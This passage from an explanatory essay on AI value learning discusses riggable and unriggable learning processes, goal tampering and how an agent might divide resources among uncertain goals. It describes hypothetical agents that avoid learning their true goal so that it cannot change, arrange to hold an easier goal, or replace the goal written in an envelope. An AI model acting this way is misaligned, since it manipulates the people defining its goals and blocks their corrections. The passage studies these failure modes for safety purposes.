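Another simulated agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". Until it asked, its learning rule counted the two goals as equally likely. It therefore avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at about 4.9. By the parents' standard, the result was worth −0.1. The agent stopped learning because it knew the answer would change its goal.

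Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the goal it expects to end up with, on average. This rules out choosing between parents in the example, but it doesn't prevent all manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to have the opposite goal. It is still equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable, but it now wants its own side to lose, which is much easier to bring about.

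A stronger requirement is that the goal depend only on facts the agent can't influence. For example, people could tell an agent to pursue whatever goal somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If they instead chose whatever goal will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent could replace it with its own. They could also choose the goal that somebody would have written if the agent had never been switched on. The agent could still tamper with the envelope, but it would learn nothing about that goal by doing so.

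Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so under this remedy designers may have to choose between preventing manipulation and allowing later corrections. The remedy also leaves out anything people would learn through the agent's help. In Chan and colleagues' bandit, the robot was useful partly because it gave people experiences they wouldn't have had otherwise. An agent that ignored the resulting preferences would be harder to corrupt, but it might keep giving people what they wanted before they had tried anything better.

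### Should the agent spread its resources over several goals?

Since some uncertainty about the goal may never go away, an agent might want to divide its resources among the possibilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that people want paperclips and a 40 percent chance that they want staples, and that value is proportional to the number of the right item. If it devotes a share x of its resources to paperclips, the expected value is

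0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,

as a fraction of the maximum. This is highest at x = 1. Making only paperclips is worth 0.6, compared with 0.52 for a 60–40 split and 0.5 for an even one. The agent should therefore stake everything on paperclips, despite a 40 percent chance that all of it will be worthless. If the two goals are equally likely, every split has the same expected value, and dividing the resources only makes the result more predictable.

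The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office-supplies example makes 50 of each item if its average estimate of θ is between 4/9 and 5/9. It does so because it can make 100 items in total that way, but only 90 if it specialises. If a mixed batch also contained only 90 items, the robot would never have a reason to prefer it.

Diminishing returns can justify a split. If value grows with the square root of the number of items, an agent that is 60 percent confident its goal is paperclips should devote about 69 percent of its resources to them, and at 90 percent confidence, about 99 percent. An agent may also want to try several things while it can still learn from people's reactions, but this reason no longer applies once it has finished learning. A compromise can be better than any split. For instance, if the agent could make a clip worth 0.7 of the maximum under either goal, it should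 make only those.

The calculation also depends on how the agent compares units of value between goals. Mindermann and Armstrong note that multiplying all of a person's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best for her, so an agent can't learn the scale from her behaviour. The scale doesn't matter to an agent that knows its goal. But if the agent with 60 percent confidence in paperclips counted each staple as worth twice as much, making only staples would be worth 0.8 and making only paperclips would still be worth 0.6, so it would make only staples even though that goal is less likely.
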